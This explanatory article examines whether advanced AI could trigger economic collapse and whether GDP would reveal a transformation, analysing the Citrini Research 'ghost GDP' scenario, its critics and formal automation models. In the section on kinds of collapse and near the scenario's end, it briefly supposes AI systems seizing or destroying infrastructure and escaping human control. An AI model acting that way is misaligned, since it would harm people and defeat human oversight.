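# Could AI cause a sudden economic collapse, and would GDP show a transformation coming?

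## What do economic collapse, transformative AI and real GDP mean?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what advanced AI would do to an economy. Some fear that automation would cut wages so quickly that consumer spending, and then production, would fall. Others expect growth many times faster than today's, perhaps with most of the gains going to whoever owns the machines. Both groups argue largely in terms of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Researchers also disagree about whether GDP would rise or fall early enough to give warning, or change much at all, if AI were transforming the economy.

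Some of this disagreement is about what the terms mean. People use "collapse" for at least four different events, and some definitions of transformative AI include a growth rate.

### Three ways to add up GDP

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up what buyers spend on final goods, what people earn from producing them, or what each industry adds to the value of its inputs. CORE Econ's *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model*, a unit of a free online textbook, shows why the three totals agree, using an economy that makes one cotton shirt. A grower sells raw cotton to a cloth maker for $50, the cloth maker sells the cloth to a shirt maker for $80, and the shirt maker sells the shirt to a consumer for $100.

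Final spending is therefore $100. Value added, meaning the price of what a firm sells minus the cost of the inputs it buys, is $50 for the grower, $30 for the cloth maker and $20 for the shirt maker, which also adds up to $100. Each firm's value added goes to somebody as wages or profit, so total income is $100 too. GDP includes only final goods because adding up all three sales, which gives $230, would count the cotton three times and the cloth twice.

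In a real economy there are several kinds of buyer. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the American accounts, and BEA (2025) sets out the spending formula as

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is business investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The minus sign misleads many readers, because imports do not reduce GDP. Retail sales data do not separate a foreign shirt from a domestic one, so C, I and G all contain some foreign production, and subtracting M takes it out again. If an American company buys $1 billion of imported chips for a data centre, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $1 billion, and GDP stays where it was.

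The three totals should be equal in theory, but they differ in practice because statisticians build them from different surveys and tax records. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts the average gap between the spending and income totals at 0.8% of GDP since 1947, with a peak of 2.7%. When the gap changes, the two methods give different growth rates for the same year.

Adding up incomes is useful for questions about automation because it separates workers from owners of capital. If $60 of the shirt's $100 goes to wages and $40 to profits, the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60%. In the United States, employers paid $15.8 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That is about half of the country's GDP. Published labour shares are often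 higher, mainly because economists also count part of what the self-employed earn as pay for work.

The split matters for spending because people differ in their propensity to consume, the share of any extra income that they spend on consumption. Suppose a worker spends 90 cents of an extra dollar and a wealthy shareholder spends 40. Moving $10 from wages to profits then lowers consumption by $5. Total spending also falls unless higher investment, government purchases or exports make up the $5. A widely read scenario from the firm Citrini Research depends on such a shortfall. The accounting alone does not determine whether anyone would fill it, because total spending equals total income in both booms and depressions.

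### Real GDP, annualised growth and productivity

Nominal GDP, or current-dollar GDP, is the total at the prices people paid. If the shirt's price goes up to $110 and nothing else changes, nominal GDP rises by 10% although the economy still makes one shirt. Real GDP removes the price change, so it shows no growth.

When an economy produces many goods, statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth in each good's quantity by its current share of spending. Suppose an economy spends 90% of its money on food and 10% on computing. If the quantity of computing doubles while the quantity of food stays the same, real GDP grows by roughly 10%, because a 100% increase applies to a tenth of spending. Statisticians update the weights every period and link the resulting growth rates into one series. This method, called chain-weighting, has odd consequences for goods that are new or become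 very cheap.

Prices are hard to measure, and the choice of price data can change the growth rate substantially. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real GDP growth at 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the estimate a month earlier. Current-dollar growth rose less, from 5.6% to 6.2%. Software investment accounted for part of the difference. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), a news agency report, attributes the software revision mainly to new producer-price data, which means that much of the extra software growth came from statisticians changing their estimate of software prices.

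American growth figures are also annualised. Output grew by about 1.1% between spring and summer, as IANS notes, and the 4.3% figure is how much it would grow in a full year at that pace. A quarterly fall in output likewise appears about four times as large.

Productivity comes in two main versions. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is the part of output that neither hours nor capital (machines, buildings, software) can account for, and economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

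growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 3%, with a labour share of 60%. Output per hour rises by about 2%. Hours contribute 0.6 points of output growth and capital contributes 1.2, which leaves 1.2 points for total factor productivity. A country that builds many data centres can raise output per hour because each worker has more equipment, with little or no gain in total factor productivity. Output per hour can also rise when production falls, if employers cut hours faster than production.

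### Four events that people call collapse

In a demand slump, people spend too little to buy everything the economy could produce, so output and employment fall. CORE Econ points out that a recession, being a period of falling output, must also be a period of falling spending, and that the drop in spending is often the cause. GDP would fall in such a slump, and the fall would show up fairly quickly because BEA publishes its first estimate about 30 days after a quarter ends.

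A financial crash is a sudden fall in the price of assets such as shares and bonds. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) lists a reassessment of AI profits as a possible trigger. It adds that even if AI makes firms more productive, tougher competition could reduce those profits, so investors could still lose money. GDP does not include share prices. If AI companies lost a trillion dollars of their value in an afternoon, production that day would not fall. GDP would fall only if companies then cancelled investment or households that felt poorer spent less, which happens after some crashes but not others.

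Wages can also fall while real GDP grows, which may well count as a collapse for the people who lose their income. But a fall in labour's share of income doesn't necessarily reduce workers' total pay. If the shirt economy doubles to $200 and the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers receive $80, up from $60. Their total pay falls only if the share drops below 30%. Either change would appear in the income side of the national accounts, but not in the headline growth rate. Even the income side may not show how many people have no wage, because it can combine all wages into one total.

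The most extreme meaning of economic collapse is a physical breakdown after people lose control of AI. Farms, power stations and factories stop serving human needs because AI systems, or people using AI, have destroyed or seized them. Destruction on that scale would greatly reduce GDP, though there might be nobody still measuring it. If AI systems kept the factories running for their own purposes and sold nothing, it is unclear what GDP would mean.

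The loss of control may not happen at the same time as the breakdown, so it matters when GDP changes. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Kokotajlo focuses on a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that this point would come years before world growth picks up, so GDP might still be growing at its ordinary rate when it arrives. He grants that it could also come years after.

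### What counts as transformative AI

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

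- AI could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of such a change.

None of these mentions GDP. The jobs test is about what AI systems can do, so AI could pass it before employers had replaced many people. A surveillance state could meet the last description even if its economy were stagnant.

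The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. Three years later, Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change from any other event on the chart, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

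Other definitions use economic growth. Kokotajlo quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines transformative AI as software that causes a "tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", and he thinks this has become the standard definition. Under this definition, AI counts as transformative only if it speeds up GDP growth, so whether transformative AI would raise growth is no longer an open question.

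Cotra's tenfold acceleration, however, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. In practice, firms take years to adopt new technology, and regulators may forbid some uses. Software could therefore meet the definition while measured growth stayed at 3%, and the national accounts would not show that it had arrived.

The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) use a broader definition in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They count AI as transformative if it breaks either of two long-standing regularities of industrial countries: fairly steady growth in output per person and a fairly steady labour share. In the models they review, AI that makes it easier for capital to replace labour typically speeds up growth and lowers the labour share. AI that shifted income from workers to owners without changing growth would still meet their definition, but not Cotra's.

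Here, "transformative AI" has the broad meaning of AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It is important to note where an argument depends on the tenfold definition instead, because the two definitions can lead to opposite answers about whether GDP would show the change.

### How fast economies grow now

World output grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to the IMF. In October 2026, the IMF put growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Geng and Liu, 2026, *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua). It forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

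Ten times the recent world growth rate is a little over 30% a year, which is roughly what economists mean by explosive growth. The world economy doubles in about 21 years at 3.4% growth, but in under three years at 30%. An AI boom that lifted American growth from 2.3% to 5% and kept it there would be historic, but it would still fall far short of the tenfold definition.

GDP growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to whether the economy is collapsing or being transformed by AI. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows annualised US growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, then 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. With swings that large, an extra percentage point of growth from AI could go unnoticed for a year or more.

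## Can GDP keep growing while consumer spending collapses?

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a scenario in which AI makes American companies much more productive and the economy crashes as a result. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. Citrini invented the figures and attached no probability to them.

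The essay popularised the phrase "ghost GDP" for output that statisticians count but that never circulates through the real economy. If such output existed, GDP could keep rising after households stopped spending, and people who watched only GDP would miss the collapse.

### From layoffs to a stock market crash

In the scenario, AI coding tools become so good by late 2025 that a competent developer can copy the main functions of a mid-sized software product in weeks. Corporate customers use this to demand discounts from their suppliers. The software company ServiceNow also loses sales because it charges per user and its customers are laying off employees who use its software. It cuts 15% of its staff and spends the savings on AI.

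Laid-off office workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. According to Citrini Research, this loop has "no natural brake". Weak sales normally make companies invest less, but here companies keep spending more on AI because it costs less than the employees it replaces. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

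Consumers also have AI agents that compare prices around the clock. This ruins businesses, such as travel sites and insurers, whose customers used to be too busy to shop around. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3% of the price to less than 1% in large cities.

The layoffs do unusual damage because they hit well-paid people. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers make up half of US employment and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, which is spending on things people could do without. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 a year driving for Uber. People like her compete with existing drivers and push down their pay. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear being laid off.

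At first, GDP grows quickly. Nominal GDP rises at mid-to-high single-digit annualised rates in 2026, and output per hour booms. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. Software companies then default on their loans, markets crash in November, and lenders start to doubt whether previously safe borrowers can repay their mortgages. In June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

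Citrini supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3–4%, a figure that is hard to reproduce. If white-collar workers account for 75% of that spending and 2% of them stop it completely, the direct loss is 1.5%. To reach 3–4%, the people laid off would have to spend far more than the average white-collar worker, or many people who still had jobs would have to cut back. The essay describes both effects but doesn't estimate the size of either.

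### How investors reacted

The S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7% on the Monday after the Citrini essay came out. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, blamed the tariffs and a continuing sell-off of companies that AI might undercut, and did not mention Citrini. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the essay the main reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

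Shares in several companies Citrini had named fell. *Stock Market Update*, a bulletin from Briefing.com, lists falls of 8.9% for the investment firm KKR and 7.2% for American Express. But IBM, which the essay does not mention, fell 13% on news that Anthropic's Claude could help modernise software written in COBOL, an old programming language. Investment firms were already under pressure because the private lender Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals. The essay probably moved some of the shares it named, but nobody can say how much of the overall fall it caused.

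The fall isn't good evidence that the scenario is likely, either. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Smith (2026) argues that analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably considered AI before a blogger named those companies. He thinks traders panicked together and sold whatever the essay mentioned. They had reason to be nervous, because investors could not tell whether AI's cost savings justified very high share prices or would sharply reduce consumer demand, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026).

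People on both sides of the argument had money in these markets. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, runs an investment portfolio that he says has gained more than 200% since May 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*). His co-author, Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, told Bloomberg TV that his firm had bet against the shares of businesses it expected AI to disrupt (Taipei Times, 2026).

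The best-known rebuttal came from Citadel Securities (2026), a market maker, which is a firm that makes money by continually buying and selling securities. Its strategist Frank Flight wrote the note for institutional clients, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not investment research. Neither firm is a disinterested forecaster, though that doesn't make either argument wrong.

### Who receives the income from AI's output?

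The economist Albrecht (2026) points out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that total output equals total income, so all output is income for somebody. He applies this to Citrini's example of a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. Somebody owns the cluster and collects the revenue. If labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, the other ten points go to owners of capital, who spend some of it and save the rest.

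The same is true of the company that cuts its wage bill by $30 million. Half of the $30 million goes to AI suppliers, who pay it out to engineers, chip makers, power companies and shareholders. The company keeps the other half as profit or passes it on to customers through lower prices.

Flight makes the same objection in terms of spending, arguing that GDP cannot grow while total spending collapses. GDP can grow while consumer spending falls, but only if other spending grows by more than consumer spending falls.

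This rules out ghost GDP as a literal description, but it is less of a problem for the rest of Citrini Research's story, in which GDP does eventually fall. High earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the drop in spending, and then the accounts show a recession. Booming productivity is also compatible with a recession if employers cut hours fast enough. A later passage about 2028 fits badly, though, because it describes output that is "still there" but no longer passes through households.

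### A ten-point shift from wages to profits

Albrecht and Flight show that the money has to go somewhere, but not that its new owners would spend enough of it. A small example shows what could happen if they didn't. Take an economy with no government or foreign trade, in which prices and interest rates stay fixed. Workers spend all their income, owners spend 40% of theirs, and companies invest 24. Output has to equal consumption plus investment, which gives

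output = investment ÷ (1 − labour share − 0.4 × profit share)

With a labour share of 60%, output is 24 ÷ 0.24, or 100. If automation cuts the labour share to 50%, the denominator rises to 0.30, so output stays at 100 only if investment rises to 30. If investment stays at 24, output falls to 80.

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 50%, investment rises | Labour share 50%, investment unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
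| Wages | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Consumption by workers | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Consumption by owners | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Investment | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| **Output** | **100** | **100** | **80** |

Output falls to 80 in rounds. At first, workers lose 10 and spend 10 less, while owners gain 10 and spend 4 more, so sales fall by 6. Workers and owners together then have 6 less income, so they cut their spending by another 4.2, and so on until output has fallen by 20.

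Profits end up back at 40. Each company cut its wage bill to raise its profits, but together the cuts reduced sales enough to cancel the gain, and workers bore the whole loss. Citrini similarly describes each company's decision as rational and the combined result as catastrophic.

GDP is accurate in both columns with the lower labour share. In one, it falls with the slump, and in the other it stays at 100 because companies spend 6 more on machines and buildings.

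Flight's conditions for a lasting slump are much stricter. He thinks it would take faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. In the example, a shift of only ten points is enough if nobody makes up the missing spending, so most of the disagreement is about whether anyone would.

### Would AI investment fill the gap?

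By Citrini's own figures, large technology companies in the scenario are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Albrecht calls this the opposite of a demand collapse.

But investment can offset a fall in consumer spending only to the extent that it increases. With the spending habits in the example, a fall in the labour share from 56% to 46% would leave a gap of 6% of GDP. Citadel Securities put AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP, so the gap would be nearly $2 trillion a year. In Citrini's story, the big technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600–800 billion a year. That is little more than Citadel's estimate for early 2026, so the increase would fill only a small part of the gap.

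The example probably exaggerates the gap, though, because real workers save some of their pay, and well-paid ones save more. If workers spent 80% of their income, moving 10 from wages to profits would at first reduce consumption by 4 instead of 6. Many professionals also own shares, so some of the people losing salaries would receive part of the extra profit.

Imports make the gap harder to fill. Suppose investment in the example rises by the required 6, but half of that increase is spent on foreign machines. Only 27 of the total investment of 30 then adds to domestic output, which settles at 90.

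Something like this has happened in the actual AI boom, which has supported American demand partly through spending by people who own shares. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the data centre buildout. The buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%. Furman warns that much of the gain could disappear if share prices fell. He also stresses that these estimates come from one model, and they leave out any effect of AI on productivity.

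### Prices, interest rates and governments

The example holds prices fixed, which critics consider the scenario's biggest mistake. When AI makes a service cheaper to produce, its price should fall, and customers can then buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Albrecht considers this the natural brake that Citrini says is missing. The journalist Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, asks readers to imagine two married nurses who keep their jobs in 2028, as most people do when unemployment is 10.2%. Insurance, holidays and buying a house all cost them less. Their real income has risen, so they might renovate their home or send their children to summer camp for longer, which creates work for other people.

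Barro also finds a contradiction in the scenario. In it, AI spreads because it saves customers so much money, yet the gains go to a few shareholders. Citrini's figures strengthen his objection. In the essay, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The AI supplier therefore receives about 1.3% of her salary, and the rest must go to her former employer's profits or to its customers. If companies compete as fiercely as they do elsewhere in the essay, most of it should go to customers. Profits would then rise little, and it is hard to see why the labour share would fall by ten points.

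Lower prices would do little for someone whose income has fallen by three quarters, and they wouldn't reduce a mortgage payment, which is fixed in dollars. If wages and prices both fell by 20%, people with mortgages would be worse off even though their pay bought as much as before. Citrini's worry about people with debts is better supported than its claim that nothing would slow the spiral.

The example also holds interest rates fixed. Albrecht argues that owners' savings finance investment, but they don't do so automatically. If an owner leaves extra profit in the bank and no company wants to borrow it, spending falls. A central bank would normally respond by cutting rates until more companies and home buyers wanted to borrow.

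Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a formal model to show that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. The economist Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, uses similar arithmetic to show that output can fall when interest rates can't go low enough, but he thinks the conditions for this are too extreme to be likely.

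Citrini Research replies that cheap credit cannot restore the value of human skills. It wouldn't restore the product manager's salary, but total spending recovers if anybody spends more, including the government. Congress could send money to households. Such payments risk inflation when production is low, as it was during the pandemic, but the risk is smaller when companies can easily produce more than they sell. In the scenario, tax receipts run 12% below projections because the US relies heavily on taxing wages. A government that borrows in its own currency could still send the payments first and change the tax system later. Shah himself wants governments to tax windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses.

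The slump therefore depends on politicians failing to act for about a year after the recession begins. In Citrini's scenario, they argue over two bills while the economy gets worse. That isn't absurd, but it makes the crash as much a political failure as a result of automation. Smith is more hopeful, because he thinks governments already know how to deal with this kind of crash. He also complains that Citrini never sets out an economic model, so readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crisis. He can imagine two ways an AI productivity boom could cause a crisis, including one in which failing businesses set off a financial crisis, but he thinks neither is very likely.

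By 2028, the AI systems in the scenario are much smarter than almost all people at almost everything and carry out research projects lasting many weeks. Unemployment of 10.2% looks low for such a world, so the scenario is cautious in that respect. But systems this capable would also speed up research, including AI research, and might be escaping human control, so office layoffs and bad mortgages might not be the most important events of 2028.

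### Rising output and falling pay

Even without ghost output, GDP can grow while most households become poorer. Suppose investment in the example rises to 31.5 when the labour share drops to 50%. GDP then grows by 5% to 105, but wages fall by an eighth, from 60 to 52.5, and total consumption falls from 76 to 73.5.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so if it fell by 10%, all other spending would have to grow by about 23% to keep GDP level. A boom in data centres could offset a modest decline in consumer spending, but probably not a collapse.

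Britain went through a mild version of this during the industrial revolution, when output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had remarked on it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited this pause as a more plausible version of Citrini's argument. Allen thinks the US and Britain have been in another pause since the early 1970s, long before modern AI. In February 2026, analysts at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains had gone largely to profits while labour's share of US GDP fell.

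A pause of this kind can happen without a crash. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, considers a milder case in which AI displaces some workers and makes others more productive. If those who gain save more of their income than those who lose did, consumption could be weaker than productivity growth would imply, even while the economy grows.

Economists disagree about whether most Americans are gaining from AI so far. Paul Krugman argues that hardly any of the benefits reach ordinary people. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction employment has risen since the boom began in late 2022, especially in the trades that build data centres, and that construction workers' real wages have been rising since mid-2022. This is evidence that AI investment pays some workers' wages, but it doesn't cover office workers, whose pay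 Citrini expects to fall first.

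## Under what conditions would automation cause a slump?

Several economists have built the kind of formal model that Citrini Research's scenario lacks. They disagree about whether anything would replace the spending of workers who lose their wages.

### Why firms might automate too much

Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, consider N identical firms whose workers are also their customers. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. The displaced worker recovers part of the lost pay through a new job or government benefits. The rest is gone, and with it the money that the worker would have spent on the firms' products. The lost sales per automated task, ℓ, are

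ℓ = share of income spent in the sector × share of lost pay not recovered × w

The firm that automates the task keeps the whole saving s. Its former employee used to buy from all N firms, so when that employee spends ℓ less, the firm loses only ℓ/N in sales and its rivals lose the rest.

The model also includes the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises as a firm moves on to harder tasks. If a firm has automated a share α of its work, the next task costs kα to integrate, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The firm stops when that cost equals what it would gain:

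kα = s − ℓ/N, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms could jointly choose the rate that maximised their total profit, they would count all of the lost sales:

kα = s − ℓ, so α = (s − ℓ)/k

Both rates have to lie between 0 and 1. The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopolist, which has no rivals that could lose sales, and it grows with the number of firms.

Several of the paper's charts assume that AI costs 30% of the wage, people spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With a wage of $1, the saving is 70 cents and the lost sales are 35 cents (0.5 × 0.7 × $1). The paper sets k equal to the wage. If there are many firms, each ignores almost all of the lost sales and automates 70% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for them jointly. With seven firms, each still automates 65%.

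The cost to the firms themselves is surprisingly large. For every $100 of original payroll, the formulas give:

| | 35% automated | 70% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, minus AI fees | $24.50 | $49.00 |
| Integration costs | $6.10 | $24.50 |
| Lost sales | $12.30 | $24.50 |
| **Change in profit** | **+$6.10** | **$0** |
| **Change in workers' income** | **−$24.50** | **−$49.00** |

At 70%, firms earn exactly what they would have earned if nobody had invented the AI, and their workers have lost half their income. Knowing this wouldn't change what firms do, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. An agreement to automate less would therefore collapse unless somebody enforced it.

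Firms can even end up worse off than they started. Suppose AI costs 60% of the wage, displaced workers recover none of their lost income and integration is free. Per dollar of wages, automating a task then saves 40 cents but eliminates 50 cents of sales across the sector. If there are two firms, each loses only 25 cents of sales from its own automation, so both automate everything and both lose 10 cents per dollar of wages replaced. In this version, the loss depends on AI saving only a modest share of the wage. Citrini's AI agent costs about 1.3% of the salary it replaces, so it would save nearly the whole wage. Lost sales could exceed that saving only if workers had spent almost all their wages in the sector and recovered almost none of their lost income.

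### Is this a slump?

In the basic model, output doesn't fall. AI does each task as well as a worker did, so firms produce as much after the layoffs as before. Customers have less money, and prices drop until everything sells. Real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, would stay the same. Falk and Tsoukalas count the result as a loss because they add up profits and wages in money. When they discuss more productive AI, they concede that this misses the extra goods people can buy when prices fall. Their model therefore shows that firms would automate too much, not that the economy would slump and produce less than it could. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), capital also puts workers out of jobs while output holds up.

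The basic model also assumes that neither owners nor AI suppliers spend any of their profits in the sector, although Albrecht would point out that all of this money is somebody's income. In an extension, Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend there. In the worked case, if integration is free and owners spend half of each 70-cent saving in the sector, they replace exactly the 35 cents that workers no longer spend. Falk and Tsoukalas consider such a high rate implausible, though workers in the example also spend half their income there. The extension still omits the 30 cents that goes to the AI supplier.

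Owners' spending does less to slow automation when integration is costly. Integration uses up nearly all of the saving from automating the last few tasks, so owners have little extra to spend, and a firm that automates those tasks still takes sales from its rivals.

Flexible wages would also narrow the gap. If the wage in the worked case settled 20% lower, competing firms would automate 50% of their tasks, compared with a jointly best rate of 22%. Wages could in principle fall until AI was no cheaper than a person, which would stop the layoffs but leave people working for 30% of their old pay.

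The result depends most on how much lost pay workers recover. If they recovered 80% instead of 30%, lost sales would drop to 10 cents per task and the jointly best rate would rise to 60%, not far below the 70% that firms choose. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas mention data centre construction as a possible source of such jobs, but doubt it would be enough, because workers who lost their jobs in past mass layoffs typically suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

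### When each firm's choice depends on the others

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) presents a model with two stable outcomes. In the model, service firms that already use AI, such as law offices and design studios, must decide whether to keep their specialists. A firm that keeps them offers a better service and retains more of each dollar of sales, but it has to pay them even when there are few customers. An automated firm pays for AI only when it has work to do. Keeping specialists is therefore worth the cost only in a busy market.

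Suppose a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a full team, which costs $200, and 60 cents if it automates and cuts its payroll to $100. The team pays for itself only if sales exceed $500. Workers spend 80% of their pay on local services, the owners live elsewhere, and clients from outside the region spend $380 at each firm. Each firm's profit then depends on what all the others do:

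| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | $540 | $460 |
| Profit with a full team | $232 | $168 |
| Profit if automated | $224 | $176 |

In both columns, a firm does best by copying its neighbours. All firms earn more when they all keep their teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone in an automated market would lose money. Expectations can decide the outcome, because firms that expect the local market to shrink cut their teams, and those cuts shrink the market.

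Banerjee and Wang find that flexible wages narrow the range of cases with two possible outcomes but don't eliminate it. Local ownership of the firms doesn't solve the problem either, because the AI fees still leave the region.

This scenario describes a region that cannot set its own interest rates and buys its AI from elsewhere. That could fit a city, or a small country that shares a currency with its neighbours. It fits the United States less well, because American AI companies pay much of their revenue to US residents and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates.

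### Would a tax on automation help?

Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that automating it costs the firm's rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the worked case with many firms, the tax is 35 cents per task. It cuts a firm's saving per task from 70 cents to 35, so the firm automates 35% of its work, the share the firms would have chosen jointly.

In the paper's analysis, a universal basic income doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because it raises the firm's sales by the same amount either way. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, since it takes the same fraction of profit whether or not the firm automates. Giving workers shares in their employer helps somewhat, because they spend part of the profits. Retraining and wage insurance help more directly by reducing the sales lost to automation.

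This test is about the incentive to automate, so it is little help in deciding how to treat a slump. Basic income would help an economy with too little spending because it would add to spending.

An early version of the paper's abstract said that *only* an automation tax could correct the problem, but the version quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai* says that such a tax can. The weaker claim fits the model better, because fully replacing displaced workers' lost pay would also close the gap, although it might discourage them from looking for work.

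A tax on automation would be hard to design. Someone would have to decide what counts as an automated task, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad. The right rate also depends on how quickly displaced workers find good jobs, which nobody knows in advance. If workers found good jobs quickly, a 35-cent tax would prevent a lot of useful automation.

Banerjee and Wang prefer to have automated firms temporarily pay firms that keep their teams. This costs the government nothing, and the payments end once every firm has rebuilt its team, because keeping the team is then profitable without them. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms would start automating again as soon as the tax ended.

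Slowing automation could also be justified even if total spending doesn't fall. Dartmouth's *Study* (2022) describes research by Dartmouth and MIT economists, who argued that automation should proceed at half its speed because firms ignore the harm to financially vulnerable workers they displace.

### A slump or a boom, depending on the central bank

Unlike these models, Fornaro and Wolf's has a central bank that can respond. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. Money wages adjust slowly, so people can be out of work for a long time. AI then lets machines take over more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%.

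Suppose the central bank keeps the real (after-inflation) interest rate unchanged. If output started at 100, it falls to about 93. Workers spend all they earn, so owners and firms have to buy the rest of output, either as consumption or as investment. In the model, they keep spending 40 at the old interest rate. They would spend more if capital income rose, but not enough to sustain the higher income. Capital income therefore stays at 40, and since it now makes up 43% of output, output must be 40 ÷ 0.43, or about 93.

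Total wages fall from 60 to 53. The paper's parameters imply that employment falls by about 13%, while people who still have jobs earn slightly more in real terms. Investment doesn't rise, because weak sales offset the greater usefulness of machines. The shortfall is permanent in the model because the central bank never reacts.

If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10%, from 100 to 110. Workers still lose at first, since their share of income falls before firms have built the new machines. But they end up with 57% of 110, or about 63, which is 5% more than the 60 they started with. Under the other policy, the same technology makes them 12% poorer.

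Fornaro and Wolf use the fixed interest rate as a benchmark and don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome. They acknowledge that their view of AI is pessimistic. If AI sped up scientific discovery, firms might expect faster growth and invest more, and richer owners might spend more. The workers in their model also own no shares, so nobody who loses wages gains from higher profits.

### Inflation first, very low interest rates later

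Full employment would be difficult to maintain. Automation initially reduces the demand for labour, so real wages have to fall if everyone is to keep a job. Employers rarely cut money wages, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. A central bank could therefore face rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation together. To keep prices stable, it would have to keep interest rates high and accept unemployment.

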